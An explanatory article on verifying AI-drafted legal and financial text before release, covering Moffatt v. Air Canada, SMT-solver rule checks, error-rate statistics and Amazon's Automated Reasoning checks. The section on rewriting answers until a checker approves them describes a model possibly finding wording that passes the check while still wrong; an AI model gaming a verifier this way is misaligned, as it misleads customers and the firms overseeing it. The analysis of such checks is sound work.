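# Checking AI-Written Legal and Financial Content Before Release: Formal and Empirical Methods

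## What it means to check an AI output before release

Banks, law firms, tax advisers and brokers use language models to draft answers, filings, reports and messages to clients. An output check is any test a firm applies to one of these drafts before releasing it. In a formal check, one program translates written rules into logic and another works out whether the draft follows from them. In an empirical check, a person or a model compares the draft with its sources, or scores it, and the firm trusts the result as far as past error rates allow. The main reason to check is liability. Lawyers and brokers have professional duties over what they file or send, but a company without such duties may also have to pay for an error, as Air Canada did in 2024.

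### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On November 11, 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver at the reduced bereavement fare and consulted the support chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, reproduces part of the chatbot's answer, which was that a passenger who had "already travelled" could get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's policy, under which passengers could not request the reduced fare after completing their travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading.

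Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. He found that the airline owed Moffatt, as a customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

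Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model, but the holding does not depend on that. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press article, dates the legal exposure of companies with chatbots to this decision. A Munich court has since similarly treated the AI-written summaries in Google's search results as Google's own content, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Google said it would appeal.

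An output check yields a decision about a single output, while an evaluation of a model yields a rate over many. If Air Canada had tested its chatbot on a thousand questions beforehand and found 990 good answers, that evaluation would have been fairly encouraging, but the one answer at issue in Moffatt's claim could still have been bad.

The gap between the two is wider for language models than for ordinary software. Many systems pick each next word at random from the model's probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes a model with 100% accuracy on its test set, and separately considers how much probability the model gives to alternatives that random sampling will eventually pick. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), which covers European data-protection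 law, says that the same system can comply in one conversation and break the law in the next with no change to its code, prompt or weights.

### Rule, source and world

A check needs something to check against. There are three candidates: a written rule, a source document, and the facts of the world. They can disagree about the same sentence. Take this one, from an invented loan offer:

"Because your monthly income is $4,500, you pay no arrangement fee."

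The lender, also invented, waives the fee for anyone earning at least $4,000 a month. If the applicant earns $4,500 and the application form shows the same figure, the sentence passes every check. If the form shows $3,500 and the model misread it, the sentence fails the source check but still passes the rule check, because someone earning $4,500 would pay no fee. If the form shows $4,500 but the applicant lost the job last week, the sentence agrees with both the rule and the form but is false. And if the model used last year's brochure and the lender has since raised the threshold to $5,000, the brochure supports the sentence but the current rule does not.

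Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace much of the confusion about AI errors to this choice of reference. In their example, a model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher working on summaries might call that an error because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher working on general questions might call it correct. Liu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state what counts as true, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. They also allow a third verdict, "unknown," besides true and false. Checking against a source often requires that verdict, because a statement missing from a document may still be true.

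In Moffatt's case, the chatbot and the policy page on Air Canada's website disagreed. Air Canada treated it as obvious that the policy page had priority, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that. The firm, however, has to decide which source has priority before it can run any check, and the natural test for the chatbot's answer was a rule check against the policy page.

Checking an output against the world is the hardest of the three checks, because at release the firm usually has only other documents to compare it with. For example, a lender who distrusts an application form asks for a payslip. The payslip is closer to the facts than the form, but the lender is still checking against a source, and the payslip may not show that the applicant was dismissed last week.

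### How a solver proves a conclusion

Formal verification starts from premises, which are statements taken as given, and a conclusion. The premises entail the conclusion if the conclusion is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true. Any combination of values counts as possible, however unlikely, unless a premise excludes it.

The loan sentence makes a small example if the lender's policy consists of two rules:

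- Anyone with a monthly income of at least $4,000 is a preferred customer.
- A preferred customer pays no arrangement fee.

The premises are these two rules plus the applicant's income of $4,500, and the conclusion is that the applicant pays no fee. To test it, the checker uses an SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. The trick is to hand the solver the premises together with the denial of the conclusion:

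```
income = 4500
if income >= 4000 then preferred
if preferred then not fee
fee                                (the denial)
```

The first two lines imply that the applicant is a preferred customer. The third line then rules out a fee, but the fourth requires one. No assignment of values satisfies all four lines, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". The premises therefore rule out the denial of the conclusion, so the conclusion follows from them. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, a tutorial page for the widely used solver Z3, proves the same pattern in general form: if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r.

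With an income of $3,800, the result changes. The solver now finds a situation that fits every line, an ordinary customer who pays the fee, so the conclusion no longer follows. The sentence may still be compatible with the rules, so the checker tests for conflict by running the solver again with the conclusion itself in place of its denial. This is also possible, because neither rule requires ordinary customers to pay. The rules leave the question open, although most human readers would assume that people below the threshold pay. A conflict arises only when the conclusion itself is impossible, as with the chatbot's answer to Moffatt, which said he could get a reduced fare after travel when the policy excluded one.

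If the premises contradict each other, this method counts every conclusion as proved, because no situation can satisfy both the premises and the denial of a conclusion. A careful checker therefore first uses the solver to confirm that the premises can all be true together.

Solvers can check sums as easily as rules, and the Moffatt decision contains two addition errors. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, but the decision gives $1,630.36. A few paragraphs later, it adds $380, $62.12 and $22.11 and gets $474.23 instead of $464.23. Both errors reduced Moffatt's damages, which should have been $670.88 on the tribunal's own figures, $20 more than it awarded. A person wrote the decision, and a check of a few lines would have caught both errors.

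The solver proves a fact about the formula, not about the original text. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) warn that when a language model mistranslates a sentence into logic, the result is a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider this worse than no certificate because it survives scrutiny that a prediction alone would not. They also concede that even with a correct translation, a claim can follow from its premises and still mislead, because readers infer more than the words entail. The standard of care in Moffatt covered both problems, since Rivers required a company's statements to be accurate and not misleading, but a solver can help only with accuracy.

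### Checks known by their error rates

Many statements in a letter or a report do not follow from any rule. Deciding whether a cited judgment supports an argument, or whether a summary is faithful to a contract, requires reading the texts. For such statements, firms use empirical checks: a second model compares the claim with its source, a statistical score has to clear a threshold, or a person reviews the draft. Kekatos and colleagues distinguish formal from empirical methods by what the check produces. A formal method produces something that a second, independent tool could verify, such as a derivation or a counterexample. A model's score of 0.93 cannot be verified this way. Firms can learn how reliable such a score is only by running the check on outputs that people have already labelled right or wrong and counting its errors. The same applies to the translation step in a formal check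 if a language model performs it.

These are invented counts for a check on 1,000 outputs, each containing a single claim:

| | Approved | Stopped | Could not examine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 630 | 90 | 180 | 900 |
| Wrong outputs | 5 | 75 | 20 | 100 |
| All outputs | 635 | 165 | 200 | 1,000 |

A false approval is a wrong output that the check lets through. The table has 5 of them.

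- The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that get through: 5 of 100, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of correct outputs that the check approves: 630 of 900, or 70%.
- Precision is the share of approved outputs that are correct: 630 of 635, or about 99.2%.
- Coverage is the part of the material that the check can examine at all: 800 of 1,000, or 80%.

Precision is high here largely because nine in ten drafts were correct before the check. If the model got worse and half its drafts were wrong, a check with the same false approval rate and recall would approve 350 correct outputs and 25 wrong ones per thousand, and precision would fall to about 93%. The false approval rate also depends on the denominator. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, divides Amazon's false approvals by all outputs checked, which would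 turn the 5% in this table into 0.5%.

Coverage is the easiest figure to leave out of a report. The 5% rate holds only if the 200 outputs in the third column go to a person. If the firm releases them because the check did not reject them, 20 more wrong outputs reach customers and the effective rate is 25%. For this reason, *FinVerify* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI-written financial claims, reports the cases where the monitor abstained. It also warns that "an accepted claim is not an audit opinion".

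A false approval rate means little unless it is reported with recall, because a check can achieve a rate of 0% by approving nothing. Its recall is then also 0%, and its precision is undefined because there are no approved outputs to take a share of. A check that approves everything has 100% recall but lets through every error.

### What zero errors can prove

Firms would like to see a zero in the false approval cell, and sometimes they do. How much it proves depends on how many chances to fail the check had. Suppose the true false approval rate is p and the test contains n independent wrong outputs. The probability that the check stops all of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The largest p still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

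(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug safety researchers rely on it. If no patient in a trial suffers a given side effect, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* puts the upper limit on the risk at 3 divided by the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts the rule to samples above 30 and raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect. The same question applies to output checks, because a false approval that the human labellers also missed will show up in the table as a success.

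To show a false approval rate below 1%, a firm therefore needs to test the check on about 300 wrong outputs and have it reject all of them. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. If one draft in ten is wrong, finding 300 wrong ones means labelling about 3,000 drafts. The firm could instead plant errors on purpose, but these may not resemble natural ones.

Published results often fall short of this. In *VeriFin*, Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) tested a solver-based check on a model's answers to 600 questions about company filings. The check approved none of the 92 wrong answers, while four rival checks approved between 6 and all 92. By the rule of three, the true rate at which the check approves wrong answers could still be as high as 3.3%. A second set had only 21 wrong answers, and the check again approved none. That is too few for the rule of three, and the exact formula gives a limit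 of about 13%. Kekatos and colleagues report the first result as none of 600 incorrect claims, which mistakes the number of questions for the number of errors and would lower the limit to 0.5%. Even 3.3% may be too low, because the 600 questions come from the filings of 28 companies. Answers about the same company's accounts can be wrong for the same reason, and 92 related errors provide less evidence than 92 independent trials.

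## Testing answers against a written policy with Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

To introduce Automated Reasoning checks, An and colleagues also use the example of an airline chatbot that wrongly promises a refund. Nearly all of the researchers work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which offers this rule-checking service to other companies through Bedrock, its platform for running language models. A company uploads a policy document, and the service translates it into logic once. It then translates each of the chatbot's answers into logic too, and an SMT solver tests whether the answer follows from the policy.

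### From a document to a policy model

An and colleagues explain the method with the admission prices of an invented park:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off. Anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors may pay up to half of their admission with credits, each worth $1. Credits cost $0.60 and come in blocks of five. Using them caps the discount at 25%.
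- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

The service first splits such a document into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that logic can express and writes them as rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers in which the operator comes before the things it applies to. Researchers call this kind of translation, from ordinary language into formal logic by a language model, autoformalization. The low-season price becomes:

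```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
```

In words, if it is the low season, the admission fee equals 0.75 times the base fee. The limit on credits becomes `(<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) feeAfterDiscount)`, so twice the number of credits may not exceed the fee after the discount. The language model also lists the variables, with a type and an English description for each. If its output is malformed, the service returns the error and the model tries again.

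Because the model handles the passages separately, it may give one concept two names or use one name for two concepts. The service therefore compares the variables by meaning, merges similar ones, renames those that share only a name, and deletes duplicate rules. The result is a policy model, which expresses the written policy as variables and logical rules.

This first version can be wrong, and AWS gives customers several ways to check it. A linter, a program that scans for common defects, lists unused variables and contradictory rules. People can also read the rules in SMT-LIB or in plain English. The service produces the English version from fixed templates because a language model might paraphrase a rule wrongly. Since February 2026, each rule has also linked to the text it came from, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026).

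AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends starting with scenarios, which the service generates from the rules. For example, a scenario might show an employee getting parental leave after three months. If the handbook requires twelve months, a person marks the scenario as impossible, and the service proposes a change to the rules. The customer then writes sample questions and answers, along with the finding each should produce. These samples also test how the service translates answers. Since November 2025, the service has been able to draft them itself (AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025)).

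Reading every rule carefully gives strong assurance, but there can be a lot of rules. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

*Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with Automated Reasoning checks*, AWS's demonstration for insurers, contains a faulty rule that a reader should have caught. Its underwriting manual lists many kinds of unacceptable driver, including new customers with three or more accidents. One rule in the policy model created from the manual makes a driver acceptable "if and only if" the number of violations is two or less. If "violations" means traffic violations, the rule on its own accepts a driver with two violations and five accidents. If it means breaches of the manual, the rule accepts a driver with two breaches, although one should be enough for rejection. The demonstration still reached the right result because its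 test driver failed several conditions at once. AWS does tell customers to edit the rules, since the process that creates them is probabilistic.

### From an answer to a finding

After the chatbot answers, three language models independently translate the customer's question and the answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (what the answer asserts about the case). For an employee who says she has worked somewhere for two years and asks about parental leave, the right premise is `tenureMonths = 24`, but a model may write 2 if the variable's description does not mention the unit. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy.

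The solver then compares the three translations by meaning, so it does not matter if two models express the same condition differently. Each translation's confidence score is the share of the three that support it. If two models translate an answer as "entry not allowed" and one as "entry allowed", the scores are 2/3 and 1/3. One translation supports another if it logically implies it, which may be true in only one direction. A translation that lets anyone with $50 enter supports one that lets seniors with $50 enter, but not the reverse. By default, the service requires a score of 3/3.

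Finally, the solver tests the premises and conclusion against the policy model, and the service returns one of seven findings. The examples below use the invented lender's policy, under which a monthly income of $4,000 makes someone a preferred customer and preferred customers pay no arrangement fee.

| Finding | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The policy and the premises entail the conclusion | "With an income of $4,500, you pay no fee." |
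| Invalid | The policy and the premises entail the opposite | "With an income of $4,500, you pay the fee." |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion is possible, but so is its opposite | "With an income of $3,800, you pay no fee." |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy, or the policy contradicts itself | "Since you are a preferred customer who pays the fee, your income must be below $4,000." |
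| TranslationAmbiguous | The translations disagree too much | "With $2,500 each, you pay no fee." (Is the income $2,500 or $5,000?) |
| NoTranslations | The policy model has no variables for the text | "The branch opens on Saturdays." |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long to process | A letter with hundreds of connected claims |

The service tests for Impossible before it tests for Valid, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises and would otherwise be marked Valid. When an answer contains several claims, the worst finding normally determines the overall result.

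Valid is the only finding that counts as approval, but like any rule check, it takes the premises as given, so the firm still needs to check the applicant's income against a source. Valid also applies only to the parts of an answer that the models could translate. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may return Valid.

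### The senior with $35.40

A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit the park in the low season. The chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of the credits | none | $9.00 |
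| Rest of the fee in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits, the visit is 35 cents over budget. Using credits reduces the discount and raises the fee to $38.125, but the visitor can cover $15 of that fee with credits that cost $9. This brings the total to $35.3375, about six cents under budget. No other number of credits works, since the total with ten is $37.54 and twenty would exceed half of the fee.

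An and colleagues gave the same policy, question and answer to two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both models approved the answer. They calculated $35.75 correctly, then dismissed credits because the discount was smaller, without calculating the price with credits.

The solver did find the route with credits. It returned Satisfiable, with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and another in which she does not. This result is too lenient on the answer, because she asked whether she could visit, and she can. The policy model treats the number of credits as an unknown, although she can choose it. A plain "yes" would therefore also be Satisfiable, since she cannot get in without credits. To be Valid, a "yes" would probably have to mention the 15 credits.

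### Results on 563 questions and answers

For their main test, An and colleagues started from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They made wrong answers by altering correct ones. For instance, deleting the condition from "you pay no fee if you earn at least $4,000" leaves a statement that is true for only some customers. They also negated answers, merged contradictory ones, and kept 14 questions that cannot be answered from the documents. This produced 377 correct items and 186 wrong ones. Because language models' output varies between runs, they ran each item three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using policy models that nobody had vetted.

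| Method | Soundness | False approval rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's check, three translations | 99.4% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's check, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three model judges, all agreeing | 98.2% | 5.4% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One model judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 8.8% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
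| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 21.1% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| RefChecker | 91.9% | 24.6% | 86.3% | 76.0% |
| MiniCheck | 88.5% | 34.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole answer | 83.8% | 49.1% | 78.3% | 87.6% |

The model judges are language models that read the policy and give a verdict directly. RefChecker, MiniCheck and FACTS Grounding compare an answer with a source document, and SelfCheckGPT compares it with other answers sampled from a model. These four approve most of the correct answers but also between a fifth and a half of the wrong ones.

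Amazon aimed for a soundness of at least 99%, and only its own check and LINC achieved it. LINC, an earlier system, translates the policy again for every question and takes a majority vote over the solver's verdicts. LINC made only one false approval but could not translate 696 of the 1,689 items, while Amazon's check failed on 5.

Using three translations instead of one cut false approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. The remaining errors may partly come from the policy model. The service translates the policy only once, so comparing three translations of an answer cannot reveal a mistake in that model. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett test for such mistakes by translating the logic back into ordinary language and then into logic again.

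The 10 false approvals are also weaker evidence than they look. Each item ran three times, so the approvals could come from as few as four different answers. The test also contained only 186 different wrong answers.

### Soundness, precision and "up to 99% accuracy"

Amazon's check approved 179 answers, and 10 of them were wrong, so its precision was 94.4%. Its soundness was 99.4%, because soundness measures the same 10 errors against all 1,689 decisions, including the 1,510 in which the check approved nothing. Soundness therefore depends heavily on how rarely a check approves anything. A check that made only 16 approvals in this test, all of them wrong, would still have met the 99% target.

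An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention and is incomplete without recall. They chose it after customers who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day said they wanted to know how likely any given request was to end in a wrong approval. An AWS vice president says in Faye's *AWS executives* (2026) that a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 travellers at an airline with 100,000 rebookings a day. If those rebookings were chatbot requests with the same mix of right and wrong answers as Amazon's test, a soundness of 99.4% would mean about 590 wrong approvals a day.

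Precision matters more to someone who has received an approved answer and must decide whether to act on it, as Moffatt did. It is also closer to the goal An and colleagues set in their introduction, that when the check reports an answer as valid, "it actually is."

They defend the low recall on the grounds that a false approval does far more harm than a false rejection. When the check doesn't approve an answer, it defers it, so the chatbot can revise the answer or a person can take over. This defence is reasonable if deferrals are easy to handle. Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong and the error rates from the test still apply. Out of 1,000 answers, Amazon's check would approve about 134 correct ones and 2 wrong ones. The single model judge with extended thinking would approve 495 correct ones and 9 wrong ones. Amazon's check thus stops seven more errors but defers about 370 more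 answers, or roughly 50 for each additional error stopped. That may be worthwhile for a mortgage offer, but it probably isn't for a question about opening a savings account.

In the main test, Automated Reasoning checks recognised 15 of every 100 correct answers. Their accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. Approving every answer would have scored 67%, because two thirds of the items were correct. AWS's advertising gives a different impression. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised tools that are "not guessing or predicting accuracy." *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which most naturally means that the checks recognise up to 99 of every 100 correct answers.

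Soundness is the only result near 99%. The release note came out three months before the first version of the paper, so its claim may rest on an earlier test, but AWS does not name one. AWS repeated the release note's sentence in November 2025, nine days after the paper's first version, and again in February 2026. AWS is more careful in its current documentation, where it says that the translation step "may contain errors" and that only the solver's step is mathematically sound.

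### A vetted airline policy

An and colleagues also measured how much vetting helps, using the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. They compared an unvetted policy model with one that people had revised over several hours. The 62 test items were sentences from the policy, questions and answers from a language model, and items that three people wrote.

| | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness |
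|---|---|---|---|
| Before vetting | 11 of 44 (25.0%) | 2 of 18 | 96.8% |
| After vetting | 20 of 44 (45.5%) | 0 of 18 | 100% |

Vetting nearly doubled recall and removed both false approvals. But the test included only 18 wrong answers, so the true false approval rate could still be as high as 15% (the 95% upper limit, from the exact formula behind the rule of three). The vetters had also run some of the tests while revising the rules, and only about a third of the items were new to them. If that third included six of the wrong answers, the upper limit on the false approval rate for unseen wrong answers is about 39%.

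The experiment is more informative about what goes wrong in a policy model. Ryanair's policy begins with a general rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Later it lists exceptions, including one for passengers denied boarding. The service turned both passages into rules without recognising the second as an exception to the first, so for a passenger denied boarding, one rule required a refund and the other excluded it. When an answer correctly promised such a passenger a refund, the service returned Impossible. Checking whether all the rules can be true together would not have caught this conflict, because they can be for any passenger who was not denied boarding.

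Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but leaves unclear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it. It also covers a death before the day of travel but not one on the day. A solver cannot resolve such questions, and the airline's staff may not agree on them either. In Werner's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook, an Amazon scientist and co-author of the paper, says that two of the field's biggest challenges are autoformalization and getting people to agree on rules and how to interpret them.

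### Rewriting an answer until the check approves it

Even with a vetted policy, the check approved fewer than half of the correct answers. AWS's main remedy is a loop in which the service returns its finding with the rules or scenarios behind it, a language model rewrites the answer, and the service checks it again.

An and colleagues tried this on policies from six businesses, all of them vetted. At first, 9% of the chatbot's answers were Valid. After three rounds, 46% were. The results by type of finding, over up to five rounds, show where the feedback helped:

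| First finding | Became Valid within five rounds |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| NoTranslations | 40.0% |
| TranslationAmbiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers. These often lack a condition, which the rewriting model can identify from the two scenarios. In the park example, the missing condition would be the 15 credits. An Impossible finding usually points to a fault in the rules or the question, which rewriting the answer can't fix.

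The 46% is based on the check's own results, however, and An and colleagues report no human judgments of these answers. Repeated checking also gives a wrong answer more chances to be approved. Suppose every rewrite leaves the answer wrong, and each version has an independent 1.8% chance of approval. After the first check and three rewrites, the chance that some version passes is 1 − 0.982⁴, or 7%. After ten rewrites it is 18%. The true rate could be lower, because the feedback corrects some errors, or higher, because the rewriting model receives the reasons its last version failed and may produce wording that passes but is still wrong.

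In a second experiment on the ConditionalQA items, the same language model rewrote answers for up to ten rounds with feedback from one checker, and other checkers then judged the final versions. When the feedback came from a version of FACTS Grounding that checks answers span by span, that checker approved 39% of answers at the start, 93% after one round and 100% after ten. The three model judges accepted only 54% of those final answers. With Amazon's feedback, the share of Valid answers rose much more slowly, from 10.5% to 23.6%.

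An and colleagues stress that Amazon's final answers had the highest soundness under the other judges, 89.9% according to the three model judges and 93.9% according to FACTS Grounding. But these figures again divide by all answers. They imply that the three model judges rejected about 43% of the answers that Amazon's check had approved, and FACTS Grounding about 26%. Both would have rejected many of these answers even if every one had been right, because in the main test the three judges rejected 68% of the correct answers and this version of FACTS Grounding rejected 29%. These error rates are too high to show whether the rewriting made Amazon's approvals less reliable.

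The clearest evidence comes from the 14 questions that human annotators judged the documents could not answer. After up to ten rounds, FACTS Grounding had approved an answer to all 14, the three model judges to 9, and Amazon's check to 1. An and colleagues count all of these as false approvals, although a rewritten answer might have said that the document did not contain the answer. If they are right, rewriting until approval made the FACTS verdict worthless on these questions, while Amazon's check remained mostly reliable. With only 14 questions, one error is still compatible with a false-approval rate of up to 30%.

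A rewritten answer can also be Valid but useless. For example, "If you have worked here for more than a year, you are eligible" follows from the policy however long the employee has worked there, so someone who asked about her own case still has to work out whether she is eligible.

### From the finding to the customer

Automated Reasoning checks return findings but do not block answers, so the company's own software must handle each result. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends sending Valid answers to the customer and putting Invalid and Satisfiable ones through the rewriting loop, with a limit of two to five rounds. If the translation is ambiguous, the chatbot should ask the customer what she meant. If the last round fails, AWS suggests sending a standard fallback message or the best version with a warning. The second option releases an answer that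 the check has not approved, so the measured false approval rate no longer applies.

The same is true of answers that the service cannot translate. AWS treats them as off-topic and lets companies send them unchecked, whereas An and colleagues counted them as not approved when they measured the 1.8%. AWS's sample code ranks NoTranslations above Valid. An answer with one proven claim and one untranslated claim therefore comes out as Valid overall, unless the developer checks the list of untranslated text, as AWS advises.

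Text can also go unchecked if a developer forgets to tag it for checking. With two of the three programming interfaces that AWS describes, the request still succeeds without an error message, and the only sign that the check didn't run is a usage counter that stays at zero.

For regulated firms, the main benefit may be having a record of each check. AWS recommends logging the answer, its translation, the rules that support it, the version of the policy and the action taken. If a customer complains, the firm can show which rule the answer relied on, and another solver can confirm the proof. In its article for financial firms, AWS also describes the findings as reproducible. The solver's results are, but the language models may translate the same answer differently on another run, which is why An and colleagues ran every item three times.

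Each validation also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so checking an answer and three rewrites would take 20 to 60 seconds, not counting the rewriting itself. An AWS guide for startups, however, gives the loop's duration as "milliseconds". The customer sees nothing until the loop finishes, because the service can only check complete answers. The delay might matter to a customer in a live chat, but not to a company that drafts letters overnight.

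An and colleagues list other limits. Numerical tables, cross-references, implicit assumptions, ambiguous pronouns and unstated time limits are hard to translate without human help. Many financial policies contain most of these; a fee schedule, for example, is usually a table. The vetting takes hours and costs more for longer documents. The altered answers in the main test may differ from the mistakes language models make on their own. An answer with a reversed conclusion may be easier to catch than one with a slightly wrong threshold. The service currently works only in English, and AWS limits each uploaded document to 50,000 characters, so companies have to split longer policies and merge the results.

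In December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, a related service that does block violations of approved policies. According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), it uses automated reasoning to check each call an AI agent makes to an outside tool against those policies. One early user, the mortgage-audit company LoanLogics, plans to use it to verify that its agents follow lenders' policies. A tool call has a fixed format, so it should be easier to compare with a rule than a paragraph of advice is, but a language model still drafts the policies.

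There is little evidence from customers of Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) quotes an executive at PwC, a consulting firm that worked with AWS on a system for power cuts, who calls the checks "a breakthrough in responsible AI". AWS claims faster responses and better accuracy for that system but gives no figures. There appears to be no independent evaluation of the checks, and outsiders cannot repeat Amazon's main test because the altered version of ConditionalQA is not public. However, anyone with an AWS account in a supported region can test the service on their own policies and labelled answers.

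## Whether the formula says what the rule says

A solver's proof is about a formula, which may not match the rule it came from. Suppose a language model translates the invented lender's threshold of "at least $4,000" as `income > 4000`. The solver will then apply the wrong rule without making any logical error. Applicants who earn $3,800 or $4,500 get the same verdict under either version, and only someone who earns exactly $4,000 gets a different one, so the lender could run thousands of checks before anyone noticed the mistake.

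A solver can also mishandle a correct formula. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports on Sundance, a new solver that ignored the commands for removing one condition before the next test. If a script tested a conclusion and then its denial, Sundance would test both together and return "unsatisfiable" under any policy. A firm can catch such bugs by running a second solver, but this doesn't help with a translation error, because both solvers receive the same wrong formula.

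### Well-formed but wrong formulas

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) measured how often a formula passes every mechanical test and is still wrong. The paper's system translates technical requirements from thirteen fields, including financial transactions, into linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The system rejects a formula if it has a syntax error, if nothing could satisfy it, or if everything would. Each requirement in the test set also had a reference formula, so another program could check whether the translation was logically equivalent to the reference.

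| Result | Share of translations |
|---|---|
| Syntactically correct | 93.7% |
| Also satisfiable and not trivially true | 86.2% |
| Equivalent to the reference formula | 27.8% |

About two thirds of the translations that passed all the mechanical tests were wrong. Quansah and Bonnah read 100 of these errors, and 41 concerned scope, meaning which parts of a sentence a condition applies to. A fee policy can easily cause the same problem: "Preferred customers and students with a guarantor pay no fee." On one reading only the students need a guarantor, and on the other preferred customers need one too. Both readings give formulas without contradictions, so a solver cannot determine which one is intended.

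The 27.8% is a poor guide to current systems because the translator was a small model with 3 billion parameters, and the commercial models in the comparison, which reached at most 15.4%, date from 2024. But better systems still make errors that mechanical tests cannot catch. *AuXSpec* (2026), which covers specifications for computer programs, reports that every error found later by proof or human review had already passed the tests and a model judge.

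### An insurer with a capital ratio of 111.09%

Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, translated financial law for 87 cases in which Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission had penalised a firm. In each case, a language model picks out the provisions that the penalty notice cites. A search through 75 laws adds related provisions, and the model turns them all into constraints for a solver. For one insurer, the rules on capital came out like this:

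| Capital ratio | Level | Needed to avoid a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 200% or more | 1 | Nothing |
| 150% to under 200% | 2 | Submit an improvement plan and execute it |
| 50% to under 150% | 3 | The same, plus two measures named `person_removed` and `asset_approved` |
| Under 50%, or negative net worth | 4 | A separate set of measures |

The model then extracted the facts. The insurer had a ratio of 111.09% and positive net worth, and it had submitted a plan but not executed it. To test for a violation, the solver checks whether the law, these facts and the statement that there is no penalty can all be true. A ratio of 111.09% puts the insurer on level 3, where it must have executed its plan. It had not, so a penalty applies and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". The solver also lists the conflicting conditions, here the capital level, the penalty rule and the missing level 3 measures,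 so an auditor can go straight to them.

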